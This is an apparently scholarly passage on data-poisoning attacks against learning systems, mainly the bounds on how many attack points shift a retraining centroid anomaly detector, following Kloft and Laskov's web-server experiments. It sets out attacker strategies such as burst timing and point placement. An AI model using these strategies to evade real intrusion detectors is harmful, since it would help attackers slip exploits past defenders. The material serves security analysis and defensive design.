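### A noise rate that does not shrink with the target error

All these rates go to zero as the target error or the margin does. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) gives a fast algorithm that tolerates a constant noise rate. The guarantee assumes that the honest inputs come from a mixture of up to 64 log-concave distributions with limited spread, and that the margin is at least 16 log(2/ε)/√v.

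This doesn't contradict the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε), whose proof relies on a disputed input that makes up only a share ε of honest traffic. Under Shen's assumptions, such isolated inputs hardly exist. For any candidate separator, almost every honest example has nearly the same total as many others. Together they form a flat slab that Shen calls a pancake. A separator that gets one of these examples wrong also gets the rest of its pancake wrong, or nearly wrong. The adversary therefore has to outweigh the whole pancake, and the pancake's share of the data doesn't shrink with ε.

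The algorithm weights the examples once, by much the same method as Awasthi and colleagues, and then minimizes the weighted hinge loss. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples on the separator cancel. If the separator misclassified an honest example, the examples in its pancake would pull toward correcting the mistake, and the weights keep the bad examples from pulling hard enough to cancel that.

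The table lists the rates for linear separators, leaving out constants.

| Work | Assumption about the honest data | Tolerable noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | (ε/v) · log(v/ε) |
| Servedio | Margin γ | εγ |
| Long and Servedio | Margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Klivans and colleagues | Uniform over a ball | ε²/log(v/ε) |
| Klivans and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(v/ε) |
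| Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | ε |
| Shen | Log-concave mixture and a margin of at least 16 log(2/ε)/√v | Constant |

The constant in Shen's theorem is 2⁻³², or about one bad example in four billion. The proved rate is therefore higher than ε/(1 + ε) only if the target error is also below about one in four billion. Shen made little effort to improve the constant, but notes that this approach can't bring it close to one half. The theorem also requires a large margin. Each distribution in the mixture has a standard deviation of at most 1/√v in any direction, so for ε = 0.1 the honest examples must be about 48 standard deviations from the boundary. For now, the result matters mainly because it shows that the tolerable noise rate need not depend on ε.

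Two later papers build on Shen's work. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) covers separators that use only k of the v attributes. Its algorithm still tolerates a constant noise rate but needs only on the order of k² log⁵ v examples, so irrelevant attributes add very little to the sample size. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) proves limits on what Shen's technique of weighting examples and then minimizing the hinge loss can achieve.

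To rely on any of these guarantees, an operator has to know that the honest data meet the assumption, but may have only poisoned data to check it on. The log-concave results also require continuous inputs, so they don't apply to a mail filter with yes-or-no attributes. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) addresses that case. The hypercube is the set of all combinations of v yes-or-no answers.

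## How many points it takes to shift a retraining detector

When every new point comes from the attacker, the number of attack points needed to shift a centroid detector far enough to admit an exploit depends on what the detector does with its old points. This number grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move if the detector keeps all its old points, but only in proportion to the distance if it keeps a fixed number. For the exploits that researchers have measured, the difference between the two is about 10%.

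The problem arose from a system that Blaine Nelson and others at Berkeley built in 2005 to detect email viruses by watching outgoing mail for signs of an infected machine. One part of the system learned only from normal messages. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that the group never considered that someone might contaminate the training data. He then set out to measure the danger, using a ball around the mean because it was easier to analyze than the more flexible boundary in the actual system. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper he wrote with Anthony Joseph. Barreno and colleagues also presented the result in a 2006 paper.

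### A detector that never forgets

The relative displacement, D, is the distance the centre has moved toward the exploit, measured in radii. If the exploit lies 1.5 radii from the honest mean, the detector accepts it once D reaches 0.5. So the attacker needs D to reach the exploit's initial distance from the boundary of the accepted region.

The detector ignores any attack point farther than r from its current centre. Only movement toward the exploit helps the attacker, so the best place for the point is at distance r from the centre, on the line toward the exploit. If the detector holds k points after adding this one, the centre moves r/k toward the exploit.

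The size of that step depends only on k, so an attacker loses nothing later by taking the longest possible step now. Starting from n honest points, M attack points give

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + M)

Each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x over the unit interval that ends at its denominator. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area from n to n + M, which gives

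D ≤ ln(1 + M/n)

and, solving for M,

M ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the centre by the first radius, 4,700 for the second and 12,700 for the third. Each radius takes e (about 2.7) times as many points as the one before, mainly because the attacker's own earlier points hold the centre back, just as the honest points do, once it has moved past them.

Nelson showed that the attack is equivalent to an old puzzle about stacking blocks at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. In the best stack of identical blocks, the top block overhangs the one below it by half its length, the next by a quarter, the next by a sixth, and so on. Reaching one block length beyond the table takes four blocks, two lengths take 31, and three take 227. In the attack, each block is 2r long and represents one retraining, and its weight is the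 number of points the attacker adds before that retraining. The honest points are an extra weight on the outer edge of the top block.

### Retraining in rounds

So far the detector has retrained after every point. Many systems retrain at intervals instead, as NIDES did with its daily updates. The ball then stays where it is between retrainings, so the attacker should send all the points of one round to the same place on the boundary. If they raise the number of stored points from M(i−1) to M(i), the centre moves by

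1 − M(i−1)/M(i)

radii. However many points the attacker sends, a round can't move the centre by more than one radius, so it would be a mistake to send them all at once. It would also be a mistake to send too many early on, because they weigh the centre down for the rest of the attack.

Barreno and colleagues first worked out the best compromise for a detector with no initial data, which has a position and a radius but no stored points. The first attack point then moves the centre by a whole radius. If the attacker sends one point in the first round and M points in all, the displacement after T rounds is

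D = T − (M(1)/M(2) + M(2)/M(3) + … + M(T−1)/M(T))

The T − 1 ratios in the brackets multiply to 1/M, however the attacker divides up the points. Numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the stored total should grow by the same factor in every round. Substituting equal ratios and solving for M gives

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

To shift the centre by D = 3 radii in T = 4 rounds, the attacker needs 27 points. The attacker sends 1, 2, 6 and 18 points in successive rounds, bringing the total to 1, 3, 9 and 27. The centre moves by one radius in the first round and by two thirds of a radius in each of the other three.

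With T = 10 the bound falls to about 9.6, and with more rounds it approaches e^(D−1), which is e², or about 7.4. An attacker can't get that low, because points come only in whole numbers. Even at one point per round, it takes 11 points to travel three radii, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11 is 3.02 and the sum is below 3 without the last term.

For D up to 1, this version of the bound is of no use, since a single point is enough. Barreno and colleagues call this an apparent deficiency in an important range, because an exploit may well lie near the boundary. It disappears when the detector starts with n honest points. The same argument about equal ratios then leads to the formula that Nelson gives:

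M ≥ n((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1)

As T grows, this bound falls toward n(e^D − 1), the number of points needed when the detector retrains after every point. The table shows the bound for n = 1,000 and two distances.

| Retraining rounds (T) | Points for D = 3 | Points for D = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 220 |
| 4 | 255,000 | 202 |
| 10 | 34,400 | 199 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 197 |
| After every point | 19,100 | 197 |

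Infrequent retraining is a strong defense against a distant exploit. With four rounds of retraining, the attacker has to quadruple the stored data in each round to move the centre three radii. Infrequent retraining does very little against an exploit just outside the boundary, because the attacker can move the centre by nearly a radius in a single round.

### A window of fixed size

A detector that never discards old points is slow to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic as well as to attacks. If it holds 100,000 points when normal traffic shifts by half a radius, its centre will have moved only half that distance after another 100,000 legitimate points. Nelson regarded the exponential bound as a positive result but conceded that the model lacked a realistic retraining policy and unrealistically let the attacker control all the data.

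In Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, the detector keeps a fixed window of n points instead. The simplest case is average-out, which subtracts a copy of the current mean for every point it adds. The best attack point is in the same place as before, one radius from the centre in the direction of the exploit. The centre now moves by r/n every time, because n no longer grows. After M points,

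D = M/n

so the attacker needs nD points. With n = 1,000, every radius costs 1,000 points, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. Kloft and Laskov found the result "surprisingly pessimistic", given that the two update rules differ only in whether the denominator grows. They concluded that such a detector is not secure against an attacker who controls all the incoming data.

If a random point is discarded, the expected displacement is again M/n. This is because the stored points average to the current centre, so the expected position of the discarded point is the centre. In a single run the attack may go somewhat faster or slower, depending on which points are discarded.

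With oldest-out, the attacker also knows in advance which point will go. Kloft and Laskov argue from this that the pessimistic result still holds, and call the rule essentially equivalent to average-out. The cost does stay linear over long distances, but oldest-out turns out to be worse for the defender. Average-out subtracts a point at the current centre, which has already moved toward the exploit. Oldest-out at first removes honest points, which on average lie where the centre started. Each exchange therefore gains the attacker not only the radius in front of the centre but also the distance the centre has already covered:

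D(i) = D(i−1) + (1 + D(i−1))/n

Over the first n attack points, this adds up to

D = (1 + 1/n)^M − 1

which is close to e^(M/n) − 1. This is the formula for the detector that never forgets, with the distance and the effort exchanged. There the effort grows exponentially with the distance, and here, for as long as honest points remain in the window, the distance grows exponentially with the effort.

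By the time the attacker has replaced the whole window, the centre has moved 1.72 radii, compared with one radius under average-out. From then on the detector discards the attacker's earlier points, and the speed settles at two radii for every n points. Once the speed is steady, the attacker's points are spread evenly along the line to the exploit. Their mean is the centre, and the newest is one radius ahead of it, so the oldest must be one radius behind. The points in the window therefore span two radii, and n new points move the window forward by that distance.

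The table compares the costs for n = 1,000, with retraining after every point. Random-out has the same expected displacement as average-out.

| Distance to cover (D) | Never forgets | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

Most designers who weren't thinking about attackers would probably choose oldest-out, since it follows changes in the traffic fastest. After n honest points have arrived, none of the old traffic is left. Under average-out, an old point's influence fades but never disappears, and about 37% of it remains after n new points.

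### Discarding the nearest point

Nearest-out looks like a better defense, because discarding the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the window varied. An attacker who sends a hundred nearly identical points mostly replaces the same point over and over. The centre moves by

(x − x(near))/n

where x(near) is the stored point closest to x, and if the two are close together it hardly moves at all.

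The attacker therefore looks for a place inside the ball that is far from every stored point. Kloft and Laskov describe this search using Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a stored point is the region closer to that point than to any other stored point, so a new input replaces the point whose cell it falls in. The best attack point in each cell is the one farthest from the stored point in the direction of the exploit, usually at a corner of the cell or on the boundary of the ball. The attacker finds this point for each of the n cells and uses the one that gains the most.

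As the ball moves, some cells end up entirely outside it. The detector then accepts no input in such a cell, so the stored point there can never be replaced and keeps holding the centre back. To avoid this, the attacker sometimes has to replace a point while it still can, even though replacing another would gain more at that moment.

How well the rule works depends on how closely the stored points are packed, and that depends on the number of dimensions. Kloft and Laskov give a rough argument that treats the cells as n small balls of equal size, which together fill the detector's ball. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the dth power of its radius. If the small balls have radius ρ, then nρ^d = r^d, and so

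ρ = r / n^(1/d)

An attack point at the edge of a cell shifts the centre by ρ/n under nearest-out, compared with r/n under average-out. The attack therefore moves the centre 1/n^(1/d) times as fast under nearest-out. For n = 100, that is 10% of the average-out speed in two dimensions, 56% in eight and 95% in a hundred.

In two dimensions, a hundred points can cover a disc fairly well, so every new point has a near neighbour. In a hundred dimensions, the same number of points leaves almost all of the ball empty, and the stored point nearest to a new point is nearly as far from it as the centre is. Removing that nearest point therefore protects the detector no better than removing the mean.

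To test this, Kloft and Laskov drew 100 starting points from a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. They set the detector's radius to reject one honest point in a thousand. They then picked a random direction and sent 500 attack points, each placed to shift the detector as far as possible in that direction. They repeated every run ten times and averaged the results.

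In every space, the displacement grew in proportion to the number of attack points. In low dimensions, 500 points moved the centre by about 1.8 radii (ln 6), which is the bound for a detector that never forgets. The displacement per point rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In high dimensions, nearest-out was less secure than average-out, under which 500 points would move the centre by five radii.

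The packed-ball argument does not predict that last result, since it always gives a speed below that of average-out. A likely reason is that the attacker has some choice about which stored point to replace. Average-out always subtracts a point at the centre. Under nearest-out, if the attacker can find a place on the boundary whose nearest neighbour lies behind the centre, the exchange gains more than a radius. The simulated attacker looked only one step ahead, and Kloft and Laskov could not work out the best complete sequence for nearest-out, so an attacker that planned further ahead might do better still.

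The speed levelled off once there were more dimensions than stored points. Kloft and Laskov proved that a best next point for the attacker always lies in the space spanned by the n stored points and the direction of the attack. This space has at most n + 1 dimensions, so adding more dimensions to the data doesn't help the attacker.

### How far away real exploits are

The exponential bound is worth having only if exploits lie far outside the accepted region. At three radii, a detector with n = 1,000 that never forgets costs the attacker about 19,100 points, more than six times the 3,000 that suffice under average-out. At 0.18 radii the figures are 197 and 180. For small distances,

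e^D − 1 ≈ D + D²/2

so the attacker's extra cost, as a share of the linear cost, is only about D/2. It reaches 50% at a distance of roughly 0.8 radii.

In Kloft and Laskov's measurements on web traffic, even the farthest of 20 real exploits lay only about 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Over so short a distance, exponential growth in the number of points needed is almost linear. Never discarding old data would have forced the attacker to send only 17 more requests, and the detector would have lost its ability to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic.

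The researchers also carried out the attack on this traffic, using 2,950 requests drawn at random from about 145,000 that they had recorded over ten days at a web server of the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin. For the exploits they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing the security of systems. They turned each request into a point by counting how often each possible three-byte sequence occurred in it, then scaling the list of counts to length 1 so that long requests would not stand out merely for being long.

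There are nearly 17 million possible three-byte sequences, so the points lie in a space with that many dimensions, but in samples of 1,000 requests, 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variation. That is still a large number for a detector with a few hundred stored points, and by the packing argument nearest-out should give it almost no protection.

Kloft and Laskov gave the detector 250 honest requests and set the radius to reject one request in a thousand. They tested only the nearest-out rule, since the others are trivial to attack. For each of the 20 exploits, they attacked a detector until it accepted the exploit, then recorded how many points that took and how far the centre had moved.

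All 20 attacks succeeded after replacing the equivalent of 2% to 35% of the stored points, or 5 to 88 requests for a window of 250. The displacement again grew linearly, but only about half as fast as average-out would allow, whereas the simulations had suggested something closer to the full rate. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the approximations needed to attack with real requests. For example, every request has length 1 after scaling, so every attack point has to lie on a sphere around the origin, and the best position is usually off that sphere.

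At half speed, attack points equal to 35% of the initial data moved the centre roughly 0.18 radii in the experiment. That is less than the bound for a detector that never forgets, which is ln 1.35, or 0.30 radii, and the bound for average-out, which is 0.35. This doesn't show that nearest-out was the safest of the three, because the bounds assume that the attacker can put a point anywhere in the ball, and the restrictions that slowed the real attack would presumably slow an attack on the other detectors too.

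### Making the distance or the window larger

D is measured in radii, so a smaller ball makes the same exploit relatively more distant, as Barreno and colleagues point out. Suppose an exploit lies 1.18 from the honest mean and the detector has r = 1 and n = 1,000. If the designer halves the radius, the centre has to travel 0.68, or 1.36 radii. The attacker then needs 1,360 points instead of 180 under average-out, and about 2,900 instead of 197 if the detector never forgets. But false alarms limit how much the designer can shrink the ball. In a space with many dimensions, honest points tend to lie at similar distances from their mean, so a ball of half the radius might reject nearly all of them.

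The way the detector represents its inputs also limits D. In the web experiment every point has length 1 and no count is negative, so a request can't be more than √2 (about 1.41) from the mean of the others. For an exploit to be three radii outside the boundary, the radius would have to be 0.35 or less, so the honest requests would have to be nearly all alike. On a server with more varied traffic, no exploit can be far enough outside the boundary for the exponential bound to seriously hinder an attacker.

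A larger window is more dependable, because the number of points an attacker needs is proportional to n in all the formulas above. Kloft and Laskov recommend it as a compromise. Their server received about ten requests a minute on average, so a window of 1,000 points covers less than two hours of traffic, and a full day needs about 14,500. With a window that large, the farthest exploit would require about 2,600 requests under average-out instead of 180.

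This also slows adaptation by exactly the same proportion, because the detector cannot distinguish the attacker's points from a legitimate change in traffic. An attacker with a script could easily send 2,600 requests. Sending them quickly would help the attacker, because legitimate requests that arrive during the attack pull the centre back.

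## When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

If an attacker sends a share ν of a detector's incoming training points, the expected displacement of the detector's centre never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. With a share of 10%, that is about 0.11 radii. An attacker who sends all the traffic can move the centre any distance, given enough points.

### Push and pull

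Kloft and Laskov proved this bound for the average-out detector. In their model, each incoming point comes from the attacker with probability ν, independently of the others. The remaining points are honest and follow a fixed distribution whose mean is the detector's starting centre, and all lie within one radius of that mean. We assume for now that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever its centre has moved.

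The best place for an attack point is still one radius ahead of the current centre, in the direction of the exploit. It moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, where n is the number of stored points. An honest point lies, on average, where the centre started. If the centre has already moved D radii, an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

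ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

The attacker's push stays the same throughout the attack, but the honest pull grows with the distance covered. The two cancel when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the centre gets no farther on average. Solving for ν gives the smallest share with which an attacker can reach a displacement of D:

ν = D/(1 + D)

The attack fails if the needed displacement, which is the distance from the exploit to the original centre minus one radius, is greater than ν/(1 − ν). One sentence in the 2012 paper mistakenly gives the condition as the full distance being less than ν/(1 − ν).

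If a share ν of the training sample is attack points, one round of training moves the mean by at most ν radii. In the next round, the attacker can place its points around the new mean, which adds up to ν², and the round after that adds up to ν³. These terms sum to ν/(1 − ν). With a share of 16%, the mean can move 0.160 radii after one round, 0.186 after two and 0.190 after three, but never more than 0.191, so repeated retraining helps a minority attacker little.

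The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of attack points per honest point. An exploit 0.179 radii outside the boundary therefore requires 0.179 attack points for each honest one. On the Berlin web server, which received about ten requests a minute, fewer than two attack requests a minute would be enough. On a site with 10,000 requests a second, the attacker would need to send about 1,800 a second. Kloft and Laskov expected the cost of that much bandwidth to deter attackers from busy sites.

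### How long the attack takes

With each incoming point, the expected gap between the centre and its ceiling shrinks by the same factor, 1 − (1 − ν)/n. After N incoming points, honest and malicious together, the expected displacement is

D = ν/(1 − ν) · (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^N)

For large n, the power is close to e^(−(1−ν)N/n).

The farthest of the 20 exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested attacks WebDAV, a component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, and needs a displacement of 0.179 radii. With ν = 0.16 the ceiling is 0.1905, so the centre has to cover 94% of the distance to it. The remaining gap is then 6%, which means

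e^(−0.84N/n) = 0.06

and N is about 3.3n. A detector with 1,000 stored points has to receive about 3,340 points, of which the attacker sends 535. An attacker who sent all the traffic would need only 179.

The table gives the figures for other shares, with n = 1,000 and the same exploit.

| Attacker's share (ν) | Ceiling (radii) | Incoming points needed | From the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | Never enough | – |
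| 15% | 0.176 | Never enough | – |
| 15.3% | 0.181 | 5,550 | 850 |
| 16% | 0.190 | 3,340 | 535 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1,570 | 315 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 394 | 197 |
| 100% | None | 179 | 179 |

The ceiling does not depend on the window size n, so a larger window slows the attack but does not change the share of traffic the attacker needs. At the Berlin server's rate, the attack with a 16% share would take between four and five hours with a window of 1,000 points, and ten times as long with 10,000.

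The rule for discarding old points also affects mainly the speed of the attack. Let D be the farthest the centre ever gets from its start on average, measured in radii. If the attacker supplied a share ν of the stored points, each of those points lies at most D + 1 radii from the start, and the honest points average zero. So D is at most ν(D + 1), which gives the same ceiling whether the detector keeps every point or discards its oldest. But at an attacker share of 16%, a detector that keeps every point would have to receive about 27,300 points before it accepted the WebDAV exploit, compared with about 1,220 for one that discards its oldest.

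Kloft and Laskov's theorem covers average-out but not nearest-out. Under nearest-out, a new honest point tends to replace another honest point and leave the attacker's points in place, so the attacker's share of the window may rise above ν. Kloft and Laskov left nearest-out aside because they had observed that it differs from average-out only by a constant factor when the attacker sends all the traffic. That may not hold when the attacker sends only part of it.

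### When the detector rejects honest points

The analysis so far assumes that the detector accepts all honest points, which is unrealistic. As the ball moves toward the exploit, honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector ignores them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises. The centre then moves farther, and more honest points fall outside the ball. If nearly all of them did, the attacker would control almost all of the accepted training data.

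Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a false-positive limit, α. If the detector begins to reject more than a share α of honest inputs, it returns to a safe state with its centre where it started. In an earlier technical report, Kloft and Laskov also had it stop updating for a time. (The formal definition in the 2012 paper has another inequality the wrong way round. As printed, the detector updates normally only while it accepts at most a share 1 − α of honest inputs. It should be at least.)

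Below the limit, rejections can help the attacker in two ways. The rejected points stop pulling, which weakens the honest pull from D to (1 − α)D at worst. They also tend to lie on the side away from the exploit, so the honest points that remain average slightly ahead of the true mean. Because every honest point lies within one radius of that mean, this effect adds at most α. The forces now balance when

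ν + (1 − ν)α = (1 − ν)(1 − α)D

so the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The numerator and denominator add up to 1, so the bound is the old formula with ν replaced by the larger share ν + α(1 − ν), as if the attacker also controlled the honest points that the detector may reject. For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the bound is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. With a loose limit of α = 0.1, it would be 0.17.

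To find a workable limit, Kloft and Laskov set the radius so that the detector would reject one honest request in a thousand. They then mixed honest requests with attack points aimed at the WebDAV exploit. After every point, they measured the false-positive rate on 500 honest requests they had set aside. For each of several values of the attacker's share of the traffic, they recorded the highest rate in ten runs of 10,000 points. They concluded that a limit of α = 0.005 would not disrupt normal operation.

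That figure is rather coarse. Half a percent of 500 requests is two and a half, so a detector with this test set would reset on the third rejection but not the second. A working system would need a much larger sample to measure the rate reliably, and it would have to know which rejected requests were honest.

### The shares that real exploits need

Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical share for each of their 20 exploits. They trained a detector on 1,000 of the Berlin requests and measured how far outside its boundary each exploit lay. Most exploits had several variants (69 in all), so Kloft and Laskov took the median distance for each exploit. They repeated the procedure ten times and put the average distances into the formula D/(1 + D).

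This formula leaves out the effect of rejected honest points. The last column of the table includes this effect, with α = 0.005, which lowers the maximum share at which the theorem guarantees that the attack falls short on average.

| Exploit | Distance outside boundary (radii) | Critical share | With α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
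| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Pajax | 0.107 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| rproxy | 0.155 | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| PHP XML-RPC | 0.172 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Of the 20 exploits, 15 have critical shares between 13.2% and 15.2%, and the other five are below 10%. The average is 12.6%. The text of the 2012 paper says that an attacker needs 5–20% of the traffic, but no exploit in its results needs more than 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov's 2010 conference paper correctly gave the range as 5–15%.

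The lower end of the range matters more to a defender. An attacker with 10% of the traffic could get five of the 20 exploits accepted, and would need the server to be vulnerable to only one of them. The shares are also a little optimistic because they are medians, and an attacker can pick the variant nearest the boundary.

Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with the farthest and the nearest exploit, against the average-out detector. For WebDAV, with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, they tried shares of 5%, 10%, 14% and 16%. The attack still fell short at 14% after the detector had received ten times as many points as it stored, and it succeeded at 16%. For a hole in ALT-N's WebAdmin, a program for managing mail servers, the prediction was 5.5%. The attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. (The paper's text gives the failing share as 0.45, which should be 0.045. With 45% of the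 traffic, the attacker would have succeeded easily.)

The simulations agree well with the theory, and Kloft and Laskov called the bounds "surprisingly tight in practice", but the simulations may be a poor guide to how hard a real attack would be. In the attack on nearest-out with real web requests, the centre moved at only about half the ideal speed. An attacker pushing at half strength would need about 26% of the traffic to balance the honest pull at a displacement of 0.179. The simulated attack succeeded with 16%, so the simulated attacker could probably place its points almost exactly where the theory would have them.

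In the WebDAV simulations, which were also meant to test the false-positive limit, an attacker with 16% of the traffic still succeeded. The limit keeps the influence of honest traffic from collapsing, but it does not stop an attacker whose share is large enough.

### Averages, bursts and changing traffic

The ceiling applies to the expected displacement, and a single attack can do better than average. Kloft and Laskov also bounded the variance, which goes to zero as the window and the length of the attack grow. They simulated half a million incoming points in two dimensions, with n = 100,000 and an attacker share of 5%, and the average of ten runs closely followed the predicted curve.

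Chance matters more in a small window. For n = 1,000 and ν = 0.14, the long-run variance bound corresponds to a standard deviation of up to 0.026 radii. The ceiling on the average displacement is then 0.163 radii, only 0.016 short of what the WebDAV exploit needs. The attacker in this model knows where the centre is, so it can wait for a favorable moment to send the exploit. Kloft and Laskov wrote that below the critical share "the attack fails even with infinite effort", but that is true only of the average. With unlimited time, chance is certain to move the centre far enough eventually. A window of 100,000 reduces the standard deviation to at most 0.0026, so the attacker would have to wait a very long time.

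A more serious problem is that in the model, independent coin tosses determine when the attacker may send a point, whereas a real attacker chooses its own timing. With n = 1,000, the attacker could send about 180 requests in a few seconds, before any honest traffic arrived to pull the centre back, and the detector would then accept the WebDAV exploit. Those 180 requests would be 1.2% of a day's requests on the Berlin server.

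Limiting the attacker's share of every 1,000 consecutive points would not fully restore the guarantee either. If the limit is 15%, the attacker can send 150 points in one burst, wait for 850 honest points, and repeat. Each burst moves the centre forward by 0.15 radii, and the honest points then undo about 57% of the total displacement. After several bursts, the peaks level off at 0.26 radii, above the ceiling of 0.176 for evenly spread points. To prevent this, the limit has to apply over stretches much shorter than the window.

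The centroid detector is more vulnerable to bursts than the learners in the PAC model. Bursts don't affect Kearns and Li's results because those learners choose a rule only after seeing the whole sample, while a retraining detector acts on what it has learned so far.

The model also assumes that the mean of honest traffic stays fixed, although designers let detectors retrain because it doesn't. If the mean moves, the ceiling moves with it. For example, if the honest mean lies 0.05 radii nearer to the WebDAV exploit at night, the attacker has to add only 0.129 radii, which takes an 11.4% share of the traffic. Honest traffic is also likely to be lighter at night, so the same number of attack points makes up a larger share. Kloft and Laskov's experiments could not show either effect, because they used honest requests drawn at random from the ten days, which removed any daily pattern.

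The theorem with the false-positive limit also requires honest traffic to be symmetric in the direction of the attack, with points as likely to lie a given distance ahead of the mean as behind it. Otherwise a reset might move the centre toward the exploit instead of away from it. Web requests probably aren't symmetric, because the detector represents them by counts that can't be negative. Kloft and Laskov acknowledged that the assumption can fail for some kernels, but found their bounds accurate in practice.

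Finally, a defender who wants to rely on the ceiling has to know ν. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies a related problem, how to tell which of two known distributions produced a sample when an adversary has contaminated part of it. The best test caps the influence of any one observation, and the right cap depends on the contaminated share. The paper proves that, for some pairs of distributions with only three possible outcomes, underestimating this share by a tiny fraction of its value makes the test no better than guessing, because its two error probabilities add up to 1 as the sample grows. Overestimating the share is safe, but can greatly increase the number of observations the test needs.

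The centroid detector does not use ν, so it can't fail in this way. If the true share is 16% instead of 15%, the ceiling rises by only 0.014 radii. But that one percentage point determines whether the WebDAV exploit falls inside or outside the ball.

### The same fraction in two theories

An attacker must control at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic to achieve a displacement of D. No learner can guarantee an error below ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. The two formulas have the same form, so each gives one in eleven when D and ε are 0.1.

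Both results come from setting the adversary's weight equal to the honest weight that opposes it. In the PAC model, the adversary sends as many false copies of a disputed message as there are honest ones, so η = (1 − η)ε. In the centroid detector, the attacker's push on the centre equals the pull of the honest points, so ν = (1 − ν)D. Since ε is a proportion of honest traffic, it can't exceed 1, so for almost any class of rules, no learner is sure to withstand a malicious majority. D, however, is a distance and can be any size. An attacker would need 75% of the traffic to move the centre by three radii. The detector can withstand a malicious majority because it starts from clean data and limits how far each new point can pull the centre.

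The formulas also differ in scope. At a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε), two different rules produce the same data, so every learner fails. The share D/(1 + D) applies to one particular detection algorithm, which settles at D when the attacker controls that share of the traffic. Another detector might do better, and one that never retrained would not move at all.

The argument from identical data does apply to detectors that have to follow their traffic, though. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states it in a general form. If an adversary contributes a share η of the data, no method can distinguish two honest distributions whose total variation distance is η/(1 − η). (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

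To apply this to a detector, suppose its inputs are points on a line and the radius is 1. It receives 900 points at 0, 100 at 1 and 100 at −1. Either the points at −1 come from an attacker and the honest mean is 0.1, or the points at 1 do and the honest mean is −0.1. The data are the same in both cases, so the safest estimate is 0, which is off by 0.1 either way. Any other estimate is off by more in one of the two cases. The attacker supplies one point in eleven, and at that share the centroid detector's ceiling is also 0.1.

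So if a detector has only the poisoned stream to work from, no method of estimating the honest mean can guarantee an error below the centroid detector's ceiling for every kind of honest traffic. A better method can help when the honest traffic is more regular. For instance, if honest points hardly varied along the line to the exploit, a hundred points one radius out in that direction would be easy to notice.

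## Attacks aimed at one chosen input

A PAC guarantee limits only average error, so a detector can meet it and still accept the one exploit an intruder needs. The bounds for the centroid detector concern a single exploit, but they apply only to that kind of detector. Since 2021, learning theorists have studied what any learner can guarantee against targeted poisoning, where the adversary corrupts the training data to make the learner misclassify one chosen input.

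### A different training set for every target

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, defined the problem in general terms. The learner's m training examples and the target input all come from the same distribution. The adversary, who sees everything, including the target, then replaces up to b of the examples. The learner trains without knowing which input is the target. The targeted error is the probability that the adversary can make the learner misclassify the target.

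*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one loan approved. The applicant doesn't care how the bank treats anyone else.

A targeted adversary, like a nasty one, chooses which examples to corrupt, but it can prepare a different corrupted sample for each target input. The targeted error therefore includes every input that the learner would get wrong after training on at least one of those samples. Under a nasty adversary, the error includes only the inputs that the learner gets wrong after training on a single corrupted sample.

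To see how large the difference can be, suppose that honest traffic consists of one common kind of message and 99 rare kinds, each making up 0.1% of traffic, and that the class of rules can label these 100 kinds in every possible way, so its VC dimension d is at least 100. The filter trains on 100,000 messages, including about 100 of each rare kind, and the adversary may replace 100 of the messages (η = 0.1%).

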